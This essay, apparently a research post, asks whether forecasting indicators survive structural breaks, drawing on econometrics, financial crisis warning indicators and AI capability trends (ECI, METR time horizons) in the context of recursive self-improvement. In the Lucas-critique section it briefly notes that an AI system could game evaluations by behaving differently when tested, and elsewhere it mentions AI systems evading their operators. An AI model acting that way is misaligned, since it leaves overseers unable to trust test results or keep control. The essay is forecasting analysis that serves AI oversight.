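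Carrying forward the latest change helps the second forecaster recover quickly, but it assumes that the change will last. If the 30-point year was a fluke and the index then rises by 15, this forecaster predicts 175 when the index is at 160. Hendry describes a comparison using data from Norway's central bank in which a version of this rule did worst over a single stretch of twelve quarters. The bank's own model did well, though it had the advantage of knowing the true future values of its outside inputs. When the researchers split the same stretch into three and forecast each year afresh, the simple rule came first more often than any other method.

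Hendry distinguishes three kinds of unpredictable outcome: an ordinary draw from a known distribution, like a roll of a die; a rare extreme draw; and a draw from a distribution that has moved. One observation may not be enough to tell the second kind from the third. Suppose the index's yearly gains had varied around 15 with a standard deviation of 3. A gain of 30, five standard deviations above the average, might be a rare extreme, but two such gains in a row would be very hard to explain unless the average had moved. With yearly data, it would take two years to see this. More frequent measurement would shorten the wait only if the readings over shorter periods were not too noisy.

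Forecasts might not recover this way during recursive self-improvement. The rule works in the example because the new speed is constant. If each gain speeds up the next, yearly gains might run 15, 30, 60 and 120, and the rule would miss by 15, then 30, then 60. Multiplying each gain by its ratio to the previous one would miss the first doubling and get the rest right, but the forecast would be far too high as soon as the acceleration slowed. A forecaster can recover from a break only by extrapolating something that has become stable, and during a feedback loop it may be unclear what that is.

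### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Anticipating a break requires much more than recovering from one. In *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) list six conditions that a forecaster must meet, all of them necessary. Their example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which was caused by an undersea earthquake. The last column applies the conditions to recursive self-improvement.

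| Condition | The 2004 tsunami | Recursive self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The break is predictable | Tension between plates built up before the earthquake | Probably: AI must become able to do research before it takes research over |
| Relevant information exists | Researchers later showed that the stress was measurable | Partly: it includes how much each gain in capability adds to research effort |
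| Forecasters have it in time | No: the Pacific had tsunami sensors, but the Indian Ocean did not | Companies have some of it, and outsiders have little |
| The forecasting model uses it | Tsunami models use the wave's location, speed and force | Models of the research loop do, but benchmark trend lines do not |
| There is a workable way to choose the model | Physics supplies one | Not yet: there is no past case on which to compare rival models |
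| The forecasts are usefully accurate, with reliable margins of error | Arrival times are predictable to within fairly small intervals | No: published inputs put the loop's strength anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2, and the threshold is 1 |

The second to fourth conditions depend on a distinction between two sets of information. One covers the normal forces, which move a variable from day to day, and the other covers the break drivers, which change how those forces work. For example, prices, incomes and interest rates normally determine how much money people in Britain keep in their current accounts. In 1984 a new banking law allowed those accounts to pay interest, and people held much more money at the same incomes and prices. Someone who tracked only the normal forces could not have predicted this increase, but someone who followed legislation in Parliament could have.

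Castle and colleagues write the expected outcome as a sum:

expected outcome = h₀(normal forces) + h₁(break drivers).

The second term is usually zero and jumps when a break occurs. A backtest over quiet periods therefore tests only h₀. In AI, the normal forces are chips, data, money and research staff, which also have the longest records. The break drivers would include the share of research that AI does without people, what companies let it do without approval, and whether any task still needs a person.

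One of their simulations closely resembles the problem with AI. A variable *z* goes up and down for 94 periods without affecting *y*, and from period 95 it affects *y* strongly. Nobody could have discovered this effect from the first 94 periods, because it did not yet exist. For most of AI's history, the quality of AI systems likewise changed a great deal but had almost no influence on the speed of AI research. In the simulation, the average of *y* rises after the break from 0 to 4, then 7.2, then 9.8, and eventually approaches 20. A standard test usually detects the change in the first period after the break, when only a fifth of the rise has happened. So early detection would be valuable even when nobody can anticipate the change.

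The fifth condition is the most serious obstacle. Castle and colleagues say that fitting a model in which a variable behaves differently after crossing a threshold requires at least one past shift. They also say they have no clear-cut economic example of anyone forecasting a break in advance. A theory can replace past cases, as physics does for tsunamis. The models of the AI research loop are an attempt at such a theory, since their threshold of 1 follows from the equations rather than from earlier crossings. However, their inputs come from human-run research.

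Forecasters can sometimes predict the effects of a structural break from a similar break elsewhere. After the 1984 banking law, economists used the way Americans had got used to similar accounts to predict how quickly British savers would get used to the new ones. If one AI company reached recursive self-improvement well before the others, its figures could help predict what would happen at the other companies, provided it shared them, but they would come too late to warn the first company.

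A successful forecast may also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the event. Castle and colleagues compare this to repairing a car's brakes. If the driver then stops in time to avoid a crash, nobody complains that the predicted accident didn't happen. But if an indicator rose and a company paused its automated research in response, a backtester who counted only completed events would record a false alarm.

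### Learning from past breaks and ignoring small ones

Other econometricians are less pessimistic about using old data. Their first reply is that past breaks can help forecast future ones. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, do this using the size and duration of past breaks, which is partial pooling applied to regimes. Their method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than methods that ignored breaks, particularly over long horizons.

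A simplified calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose a capability index has had a break once every ten years on average. The chance of a break next year is then 10 per cent, so ignoring breaks usually does no harm. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Suppose also that yearly gains in the four regimes so far were 8, 12, 15 and 25 points, with an average of 15 and a standard deviation of about 7. If regimes follow a bell curve, a new one has roughly an 8 per cent chance of reaching 30 points or more. The chance of moving into such a fast regime in any given year is therefore a little under 1 per cent. This forecast is better than one that treats the doubling as impossible, but it can't be used to predict the year in which the doubling will come.

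The method also assumes that the next regime comes from the same family as the earlier ones. Hendry gives two cases where something like this was true. Economists had added corrections for changes in purchase tax to a model of British consumer spending, and the same corrections later predicted the effects of introducing value-added tax and of doubling it in 1979. A correction for money demand in the First World War also fit the Second. In both cases the new regime resembled an earlier one, but the calculation above draws only on regimes in which people did the AI research.

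The second reply is that many breaks are too small to matter. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, start from a dilemma that every forecaster has after a break. Old data are biased, because they come from the previous regime, but throwing them away leaves few observations and so a noisy estimate. For a series that varies around a constant average, with a break in that average on a known date, using all the data is at least as accurate if

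(size of the break)² ≤ σ² / (*T* × τ × (1 − τ)).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, *T* is the number of observations and τ is the share of them before the break. For ten years of monthly data with a break in the middle, the limit is 0.18 standard deviations. Forecasters seldom know the exact date of the break, and Boot and Pick calculate that not knowing it roughly doubles the limit, to about 0.36.

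They applied a test built on this idea to 130 monthly series on the US economy, using ten-year windows. With a forecasting model that used one month of past values, a standard test found a break in 21.9 per cent of the windows, but only 10.2 per cent had a break large enough to matter for forecasting. With six months of past values, the figures fell to 11.4 and 3.7 per cent. Some series on jobs and consumer spending had important breaks in up to 70 per cent of windows, while prices and the stock market had hardly any.

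These results are a good reason not to abandon an AI trend after every small deviation, but they are much less reassuring about recursive self-improvement. Boot and Pick show that small breaks are common and usually harmless for forecasts a month ahead. Nobody expects a self-amplifying loop to stay small, but it might look small for the first year or two. A forecaster who followed their advice would then ignore it, which would be the right choice for predicting the next month but the wrong one if later accuracy also counted.

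### Which kind of change would it be?

Recursive self-improvement would mainly be a plain structural break. It would change how research gets done, and therefore the growth rate, even if nobody had adapted to a policy or cared about an indicator. Lucas noted in a footnote that not all drift comes from people adjusting their decisions, and gave the example of shifts in production caused by new technology. If this is right, a capability index could still measure capability, but extrapolations from it would fail. Updating them frequently would correct some of the error.

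Strictly, the Lucas mechanism requires someone to respond to the indicator or to the rule attached to it. AI companies have reasons to respond, because high benchmark scores attract customers and crossing a safety threshold brings costs. Suppose that, for earlier models, every 10 points on a coding test came with another hour of work that the model could complete alone. A company then trains its next model on problems much like those in the test, and the model scores 20 points higher but can't complete any longer tasks. Anyone using the old relation will overestimate the model by two hours. Or suppose that regulators restrict models scoring above 80, and a company that could have reached 85 stops training for the test at 79. In both cases, the meaning of the score has changed because people used it. Economists call a general version of this Goodhart's law. An AI system could also respond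 in this way, by behaving differently when tested.

Testers could find out which mechanism was at work by comparing scores on public benchmarks with scores on private tests that companies had never seen. If the growth rate itself had changed, both sets of scores should rise faster, and practical measures such as the time needed to finish a research project should also improve faster. If companies were training towards the public benchmarks, the public scores should pull ahead of the private ones. The gap between them is an average, and according to Hendry, shifts in averages are the easy kind to detect.

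Timing would also help distinguish a response to a rule from a plain break. A response should begin around the time the rule is announced or takes effect, as with long-term interest rates after October 1979, and should be weaker at companies the rule doesn't cover. A plain break should follow the growth of AI's share in research, whether or not any rule has changed. Testers could also watch what happens when a company drops a threshold. If the threshold had distorted the relation between score and ability, that relation should move back, but there is no reason to expect a change in how research is produced to reverse.

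Both mechanisms could operate at once. If a company gave AI systems that do research the goal of raising a benchmark score, those systems would be both speeding up research and learning to satisfy the benchmark. Scores would then rise for both reasons, and only tests that the systems could not see or infer would separate the two.

Lucas thought economists could learn to forecast how people respond to policy if governments followed stable rules that everyone understood, because there would then be a usable record of behaviour under each rule. By that standard, safety thresholds that companies revise every year or so are hard to evaluate. Each revision changes what developers have reason to aim for before testers can learn how scores and abilities were related under the previous version.

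## Did financial warning indicators work in a new kind of crisis?

Economists have fitted warning indicators to one set of financial crises and then tested them on later crises that seemed to have different causes, which nobody can yet do for AI. The main tests used the Asian crisis of 1997, when the currencies of Thailand, Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia collapsed, and the global crisis of 2008.

### The signals method

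A central bank can defend its currency by selling its reserves of foreign money, so pressure on a currency shows up as either a falling exchange rate or falling reserves. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, combined the two into a monthly index and counted a month as a crisis if the index was more than three standard deviations above its average. They then tracked 15 indicators, including exports, bank lending, share prices and reserves, and treated an indicator crossing its threshold as a signal that a crisis might come within 24 months.

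Each threshold is a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for lending growth is the 80th percentile, a signal occurs whenever lending growth is in the top fifth of that country's past values. Every country has the same percentile threshold, which corresponds to a higher growth rate in a volatile economy than in a calm one.

To choose the percentile, the researchers compared

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / hit rate.

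Both rates count months, so the hit rate here is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. A signal divides the odds of a crisis by the ratio, so an indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless. If a crisis normally follows 20 per cent of months, the odds are 1 to 4, and a signal from an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 raises them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent.

### The test on Asia

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked what an analyst using this method in late 1996 would have predicted. They fitted the thresholds to 23 countries and about 70 crises, using data from 1970 to April 1995. They ended the data there because an analyst working just before the Thai crisis of July 1997 could not have known whether later signals were right. Only eight of the 15 indicators had a ratio below 1, whereas Kaminsky and her colleagues had found 12. The best indicator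 was an overvalued currency, with a ratio of 0.25.

Berg and Pattillo then combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with low ratios. They applied it to the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, which gave 460 monthly readings, 27 per cent of them before a crisis. For the last row of the table, they added two variables that economists already considered important before 1997: the current account balance (roughly a country's trade balance plus its income from abroad) and the ratio of broad money (cash and bank deposits) to reserves.

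| Version of the model | Alarms | Alarms followed by a crisis | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, alarm above 50% probability | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4% | 0.3% |
| Original, alarm above 25% | 83 | 31 (37%) | 25% | 15% |
| Two variables added, alarm above 25% | 98 | 39 (40%) | 32% | 17% |

In the second row, 63 per cent of the alarms were false even though the false-alarm rate was only 15 per cent, because there were almost three times as many quiet months as pre-crisis ones. The chance of a crisis was 37 per cent after an alarm, compared with 27 per cent across all months. That is better than guessing, but the model missed three quarters of the pre-crisis months.

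The first row shows a weakness of the noise-to-signal ratio. At the stricter 50 per cent cutoff, the alarm missed 96 per cent of the pre-crisis months, yet its ratio is about 0.07, which looks far better than the 0.6 at the 25 per cent cutoff. A tester who minimizes this ratio alone can end up with an alarm that hardly ever goes off.

The model did somewhat better at ranking countries by risk. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with how badly the countries fared in 1997. However, it put Thailand, the worst hit, 16th out of 23, and Indonesia 18th. The two added variables moved Thailand up to seventh. Throughout 1996 the model gave Brazil and the Philippines a risk above 30 per cent, and Thailand and Indonesia a risk below 17 per cent. Brazil's currency collapsed in January 1999, just after the 24-month window for the last of its 1996 alarms for Brazil closed.

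Berg and Pattillo answer the question in their title with "yes, but not very well". Even that may be generous, because one crisis can account for up to 20 of the monthly readings, so the 122 pre-crisis months could have come from as few as seven countries.

Two rival models did no better than guesswork. One explained 69 per cent of the differences in how hard 20 countries were hit after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, the best version explained 5 per cent. One of its creators later made some apparently small changes, and a version fitted only to the 1994–95 data then predicted 1997 well. But he had chosen the changes after seeing 1997, and the new model did poorly on the crises of 1998. Holding back data is therefore a weak safeguard if the person designing the model already knows what happened. Anyone who now tests an AI indicator on the jump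 of 2024 has the same problem.

Economists disagreed about how new the Asian crisis was. Some blamed poor bank supervision and corruption, which the standard data did not cover, or a panic that could have struck healthy economies. Kaminsky (2000) studied 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that the Asian ones were not a new variety, since they too occurred in economies already in distress. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that an extended version of the signals method anticipated some of the 1997–98 crises fairly well. If Kaminsky is right, the trial is less encouraging about transfer to new kinds of crisis, because the model missed most of the warning months even though the crisis was of a familiar kind.

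Later work found that the thresholds were part of the problem. *Signaling Crises* found that choosing thresholds to suit past crises makes a model fit those crises too closely and predict new ones worse. Sarlin and von Schweinitz add in *Optimizing policymakers’ loss functions in crisis prediction* that such thresholds are unstable when researchers re-estimate them as new data arrive. This matters for AI safety rules that depend on a threshold, because an indicator can stay informative while its best threshold changes.

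### 2008: over sixty causes and one robust predictor

The 2008 crisis was less like the earlier ones. It began in the United States, spread almost everywhere within months and hurt rich countries more than poor ones. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested whether data from 2006 or earlier could explain which countries suffered most. They considered this an easy first step because they already knew that a crisis had happened and which countries it had hurt.

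They covered 107 countries and over sixty possible causes, from bank regulation and house prices to government debt. They had four measures of damage for 2008: the change in output, in share prices, in the exchange rate and in the country's credit rating. They treated severity as something nobody observes directly and estimated two equations together:

measure of damage = β × severity + noise

severity = γ × possible cause + noise.

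The resulting ranking was plausible, with Iceland at the top, but the causes explained little of it. Neither the rise in house prices nor the quality of regulation had a clear effect. With over sixty candidates and the usual 5 per cent test, about three should look significant by chance. Seven did in the main version, but most of them weakened or disappeared when Rose and Spiegel varied the method. The effect of the current account, for instance, vanished when they controlled for each country's region and income group. Only the rise in the stock market between 2003 and 2006, measured relative to output, stayed significant throughout.

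When a crisis spreads between countries, the damage to each one might depend more on its links to other countries than on conditions at home. Rose and Spiegel (2009) also tested this, in a companion paper, and found that countries with heavy exposure to American assets or trade did no worse than others and, if anything, did slightly better.

### Why Frankel and Saravelos found more

In *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, Frankel and Saravelos (2012) started with indicators from earlier research rather than with theories about 2008. They counted how many of 83 earlier studies had found each indicator statistically significant. Reserves were significant in 50 studies and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price levels) in 48. No other indicator reached 30. They then tested about 50 variables from 2007 or earlier against several measures of damage.

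Reserves worked again as a warning indicator. Frankel and Saravelos measured them in five ways, for example relative to output or to foreign debt, and compared each with five kinds of damage. Thirteen of the 25 combinations were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone should produce one or two. The tests overlap a good deal, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent successes would be. A currency that had risen a lot in real terms was more likely to fall, but past appreciation did not clearly predict the other kinds of damage.

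Frankel and Saravelos think the difference in dates probably explains most of the disagreement. Rose and Spiegel measured damage over the calendar year 2008. Frankel and Saravelos measured losses in currencies and shares from 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, to early March 2009. For example, a currency that gained 15 per cent from January to mid-September, lost 15 per cent by the end of December and then lost 10 per cent more by March would have fallen by about 2 per cent over the calendar year but by 23.5 per cent from mid-September to March. The calendar year also counts the last months of a boom as part of the outcome, which hides the danger the boom created.

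The results also depended on how each study measured damage. Rose and Spiegel combined their measures into one severity score, but countries suffered in different ways. The Baltic states kept their currencies tied to the euro and had some of the deepest recessions, while Poland let its currency fall sharply and its economy did comparatively well. In Frankel and Saravelos's data, the correlation between changes in exchange rates and changes in output was only 0.17. An indicator that predicts only currency losses will therefore look weak against a combined score. The samples also differed, since Rose and Spiegel left out the poorest countries, while Frankel and Saravelos had exchange rates for 156 countries but industrial output for only 58.

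The shorter window is the better measure of this crisis, because most of the world was still growing in early 2008. But Frankel and Saravelos set its end at the low point of world share prices, which nobody could have identified in advance. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011) tried other measures of damage and other groups of countries and still found few reliable indicators, though countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected. Frankel and Saravelos object that this update still used annual data. The case for reserves as a warning indicator is fairly good, but it would be stronger if it did not depend on the choice of time window and data frequency.

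### Which indicators carried over?

The table compares Berg and Pattillo's noise-to-signal ratios for 1970–1995 with the results for 2008.

| Indicator | Ratio, 1970–1995 | Result for 2008–09 | Possible mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overvalued currency | 0.25 | Predicted currency losses only | An overpriced currency has further to fall |
| Current account deficit | 0.42 | Mattered in some tests | The country needs foreigners to keep lending |
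| Falling or low reserves | 0.44 | Significant in 13 of 25 tests | The central bank has less to spend when investors flee |
| Growth in lending | 0.78 | Significant in 3 of 10 tests | Banks accept weaker borrowers during a boom |
| Growth in output | 1.14 | Fast growth went with bigger falls in output | Unclear, since both slumps and booms can do harm |
| Growth in share prices | 1.59 | Rose and Spiegel's only robust predictor, but no clear effect in Frankel and Saravelos's tests | Inflated prices have further to fall |

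Reserves and the exchange rate, the two indicators with the best record in the older studies, also worked at least partly in 2008. Both are linked to crises by a simple mechanism that applies whatever starts the panic. Economic growth was the least reliable indicator. Slow growth was the warning sign in earlier research, but in 2008 the warning sign was fast growth, perhaps because it had come from credit booms.

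This somewhat supports the view that forecasters should trust an indicator only as far as they understand the causes behind it. But a good causal story did not guarantee that an indicator would work. House prices and lax regulation appear in almost every account of what caused the 2008 crisis, yet neither predicted which countries would suffer. Discarding every indicator with a poor record would also have been a mistake, because share prices had one of the worst ratios before 1995 but were the best predictor in one study of 2008.

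### Who is vulnerable, and when?

The successes of 2008 were all in predicting which countries would suffer most if a shock came, not when it would come. Frankel and Saravelos took the date of the crisis as given and did not try to explain its origin. The signals method is meant to predict timing, but only to within 24 months. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports Edison's later findings that the method can identify vulnerable countries but gives many false alarms and can't predict the exact date of a crisis.

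The mechanisms in the table help explain this. Large reserves limit the damage once investors flee, but they have little effect on when an American investment bank fails. Suppose a global shock has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, and would cause a crisis in 60 per cent of vulnerable countries and 20 per cent of the others. The yearly risk is 3 per cent for a vulnerable country and 1 per cent for the rest. An indicator that identified the vulnerable countries perfectly would flag those with three times the risk of the others, yet 97 per cent of its yearly alarms would be false.

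A backtest can make crises look easier to time than they were, because governments publish economic figures late and then revise them. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* sets up a stricter test for the years after 2008. It fits the signals method and a regression model to data from 1991–2010 for 15 countries in Latin America, Asia, and central and eastern Europe, then predicts crises up to 2017. Backtests of AI forecasts need the same care, because companies may use a model internally for months before outsiders can measure it.

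The comparison with AI is limited mainly by the small number of AI cases. Berg and Pattillo had about 70 crises to learn from, and Rose and Spiegel could compare 107 countries hit by the same shock, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. The crises of 1997 and 2008 were also less new than recursive self-improvement would be. Currencies fell and output shrank much as they had in earlier crises, so economists could still recognize a crisis with existing measures.

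Forecasts of vulnerability would also be less useful for AI. A ranking of companies by how much of their research AI does, or of AI systems by how easily they could evade their operators, would help regulators decide where to look first. But if the first case of recursive self-improvement or serious loss of control affected everyone, when it started would matter more than which company it started in, and the financial indicators were worst at predicting timing.

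## Did AI trend indicators survive the change of method in 2024?

Economists could test their indicators on crises that seemed new. The nearest equivalent for AI is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. The training method changed but people still did the research, so the case lies somewhere between a bigger training run and recursive self-improvement.

Until then, companies had improved language models mainly by training them to predict text, with ever more data and computing power. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, relied much more on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check, as in maths and coding. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models also use more computing power per question because they work through problems at length.

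### How the index works

Single benchmarks wear out quickly. Two old models may both score zero on a hard test, and two new ones may both score nearly 100 per cent on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

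score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.

Suppose α is 4 on both an easy and a hard benchmark, and one model scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. The model's capability is then half a unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and half a unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are one unit apart. If an older model scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark and a newer one scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, the newer model is one unit more capable, even though the two were never run on the same benchmark.

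Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in capability they found over time wasn't built into the method. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published ECI rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which makes one unit on the original scale about 24 ECI points.

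### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues asked what a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have predicted. They chose that date as the worst case for the forecast, because every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year, and it fell further short when they added the sparse data from before 2023.

The size of the miss depends heavily on where the line starts. In scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, five models set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A straight line through them rises 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Adding LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 110, steepens the line to 9.3 points a year and raises the forecast to 140. The old trend was therefore hard to estimate even before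 the method changed.

Forecasts could have recovered quickly. The six reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and August 2025 lie close to a line rising 14 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it gives about 162, and Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 that month. This fits Hendry's view that forecasters can recover from a break once the new growth rate is steady. (The test flatters the forecaster a little, because Epoch AI has re-estimated the scores since 2025.)

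### When did the pace change?

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight segments to the record scores and estimated the breakpoint from the data. Their test flags an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one. On the real data, the break fell in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, which was just too small to be flagged.

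Other reasonable choices of data and method lead to different conclusions. Ho and colleagues found a factor of about 1.7 with the data from before 2023. Epoch AI used scores going back to December 2021 and found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its September 2026 analysis starts at GPT-4 and draws separate lines for reasoning models and other models. These lines rise by 14 and 6 points a year, a ratio that would have set off the alarm.

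Ho and colleagues located the April 2024 break using data from 2025, so it wasn't an early warning of the first reasoning models, which came five months after the break. The early date may come partly from the method, which fits two line segments that have to meet. At the launch of o1-mini, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is almost five points above its line for other models. Segments that have to meet can't show such a jump, so they bend earlier. If we extend Epoch AI's two lines backwards, they cross in February 2024.

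But progress may really have sped up before September. Among models without the new training, the record rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the next eleven months. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about four or five points either way, so the slow stretch may be partly noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The new method is the most likely cause of the speed-up, but the index can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

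That report compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's task lengths and a maths index), the best curve had a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the new growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests models by giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards maths and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. An alarm based on the ECI could therefore detect a speed-up in those subjects that is not happening in AI generally.

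### What one alarm is worth

Because the historical record contains only one such change, Ho and colleagues also tested their detector on simulated data. The simulated models improved steadily until their pace suddenly rose two-, four- or eightfold, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the detector caught a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

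Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 per cent faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

They then ran the detector on simulated data with no acceleration. It gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, varying from 14 to 54 per cent with the noise and the length of the observation period. A slope measured over a few months is very unstable, which probably explains both the quick detections and the frequent false alarms.

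Suppose someone monitoring the trend thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the pace has doubled, and that the detector would catch 90 per cent of real doublings (an assumed figure). Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities after one reading.

| False-alarm rate | Probability of a doubling after an alarm | Probability after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
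| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

At the average false-alarm rate, one alarm roughly doubles the monitor's probability that the pace has changed, but it most likely has not. An alarm therefore warrants a closer look but is a poor reason to halt a training run. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability to 38 per cent if it were independent of the first, but AI measures cover many of the same models and share much of their emphasis on coding. Ho and colleagues likewise recommend using the detector to flag cases for further investigation. They call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing better ones from statistics.

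An alarm in 2024 would have been right about the pace of progress, but it wouldn't have shown the cause, and it would have been wrong as a warning of recursive self-improvement. The factor of 1.95 is almost the same as the 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause of that speed-up is uncertain.

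### Task length before and after

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a second indicator with data from before and after the change. METR gives each model a set of mostly software tasks, fits an S-shaped curve of its success rate against how long the tasks take humans, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The result is an average over very uneven abilities. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

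*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported the seven-month doubling time in March 2025 and added that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task set and re-estimated the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set of 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
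| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the top right figure, METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models. The top row includes the fast recent years, so the table understates the difference between the old and new pace. The table also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR believes the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that this changed the trend.

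The two indicators agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula converts the slopes before and after the break into doubling times of about 195 and 100 days. They fitted the formula to METR's data, so this is a check on consistency rather than independent confirmation. The indicators differ more on the size and date of the speed-up, which Epoch AI puts at 90 per cent in April 2024 for the ECI and 40 per cent in October 2024 for the time horizon.

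The change was also harder to see at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, almost a year after the first reasoning models, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the newest models well. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The same month, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake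 had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less. METR later added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be distorted if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks.

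In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These results roughly test the January trends. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would raise that to about 19, 36 and 89 hours a year later. If a working week is 40 hours, the middle figure was closest, though METR had changed the tasks in between. The pre-2024 trend was again too slow and the steepest recent trend was too fast, each by a factor of about two.

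### What carried over to the new method

Both indicators kept measuring capability after the method changed. For the ECI, the same S-shaped formula fits most benchmarks well when there are many scores. Companies also don't seem to have distorted the scale much by targeting particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared newer benchmarks that AI companies report results on with ones they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

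Neither indicator predicted the change. Forecasters could tell from the old scores how fast models were improving, but not that a new training method was about to work. In structural-break terms, the scores tracked the normal forces, while the break driver was an idea inside a few companies.

This supports trusting the ECI through another change of method. Before 2024, it was reasonable to suspect that the scale worked only for models that improved through bigger training runs, and reasoning models could have confirmed that. But one new method is a very small sample. By the rule used earlier for hit rates, one success in one trial gives a 67 per cent chance that the scale will survive the next change of method, with a plausible range from 16 to 99 per cent.

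The case is much weaker evidence about a change in who does the research. People did the research both before and after September 2024, so the "always" and "until" hypotheses predicted the same result, and that result doesn't change the odds between them. The quick recovery of forecasts also depended on the new pace being steady, and a feedback loop might not produce a steady pace.

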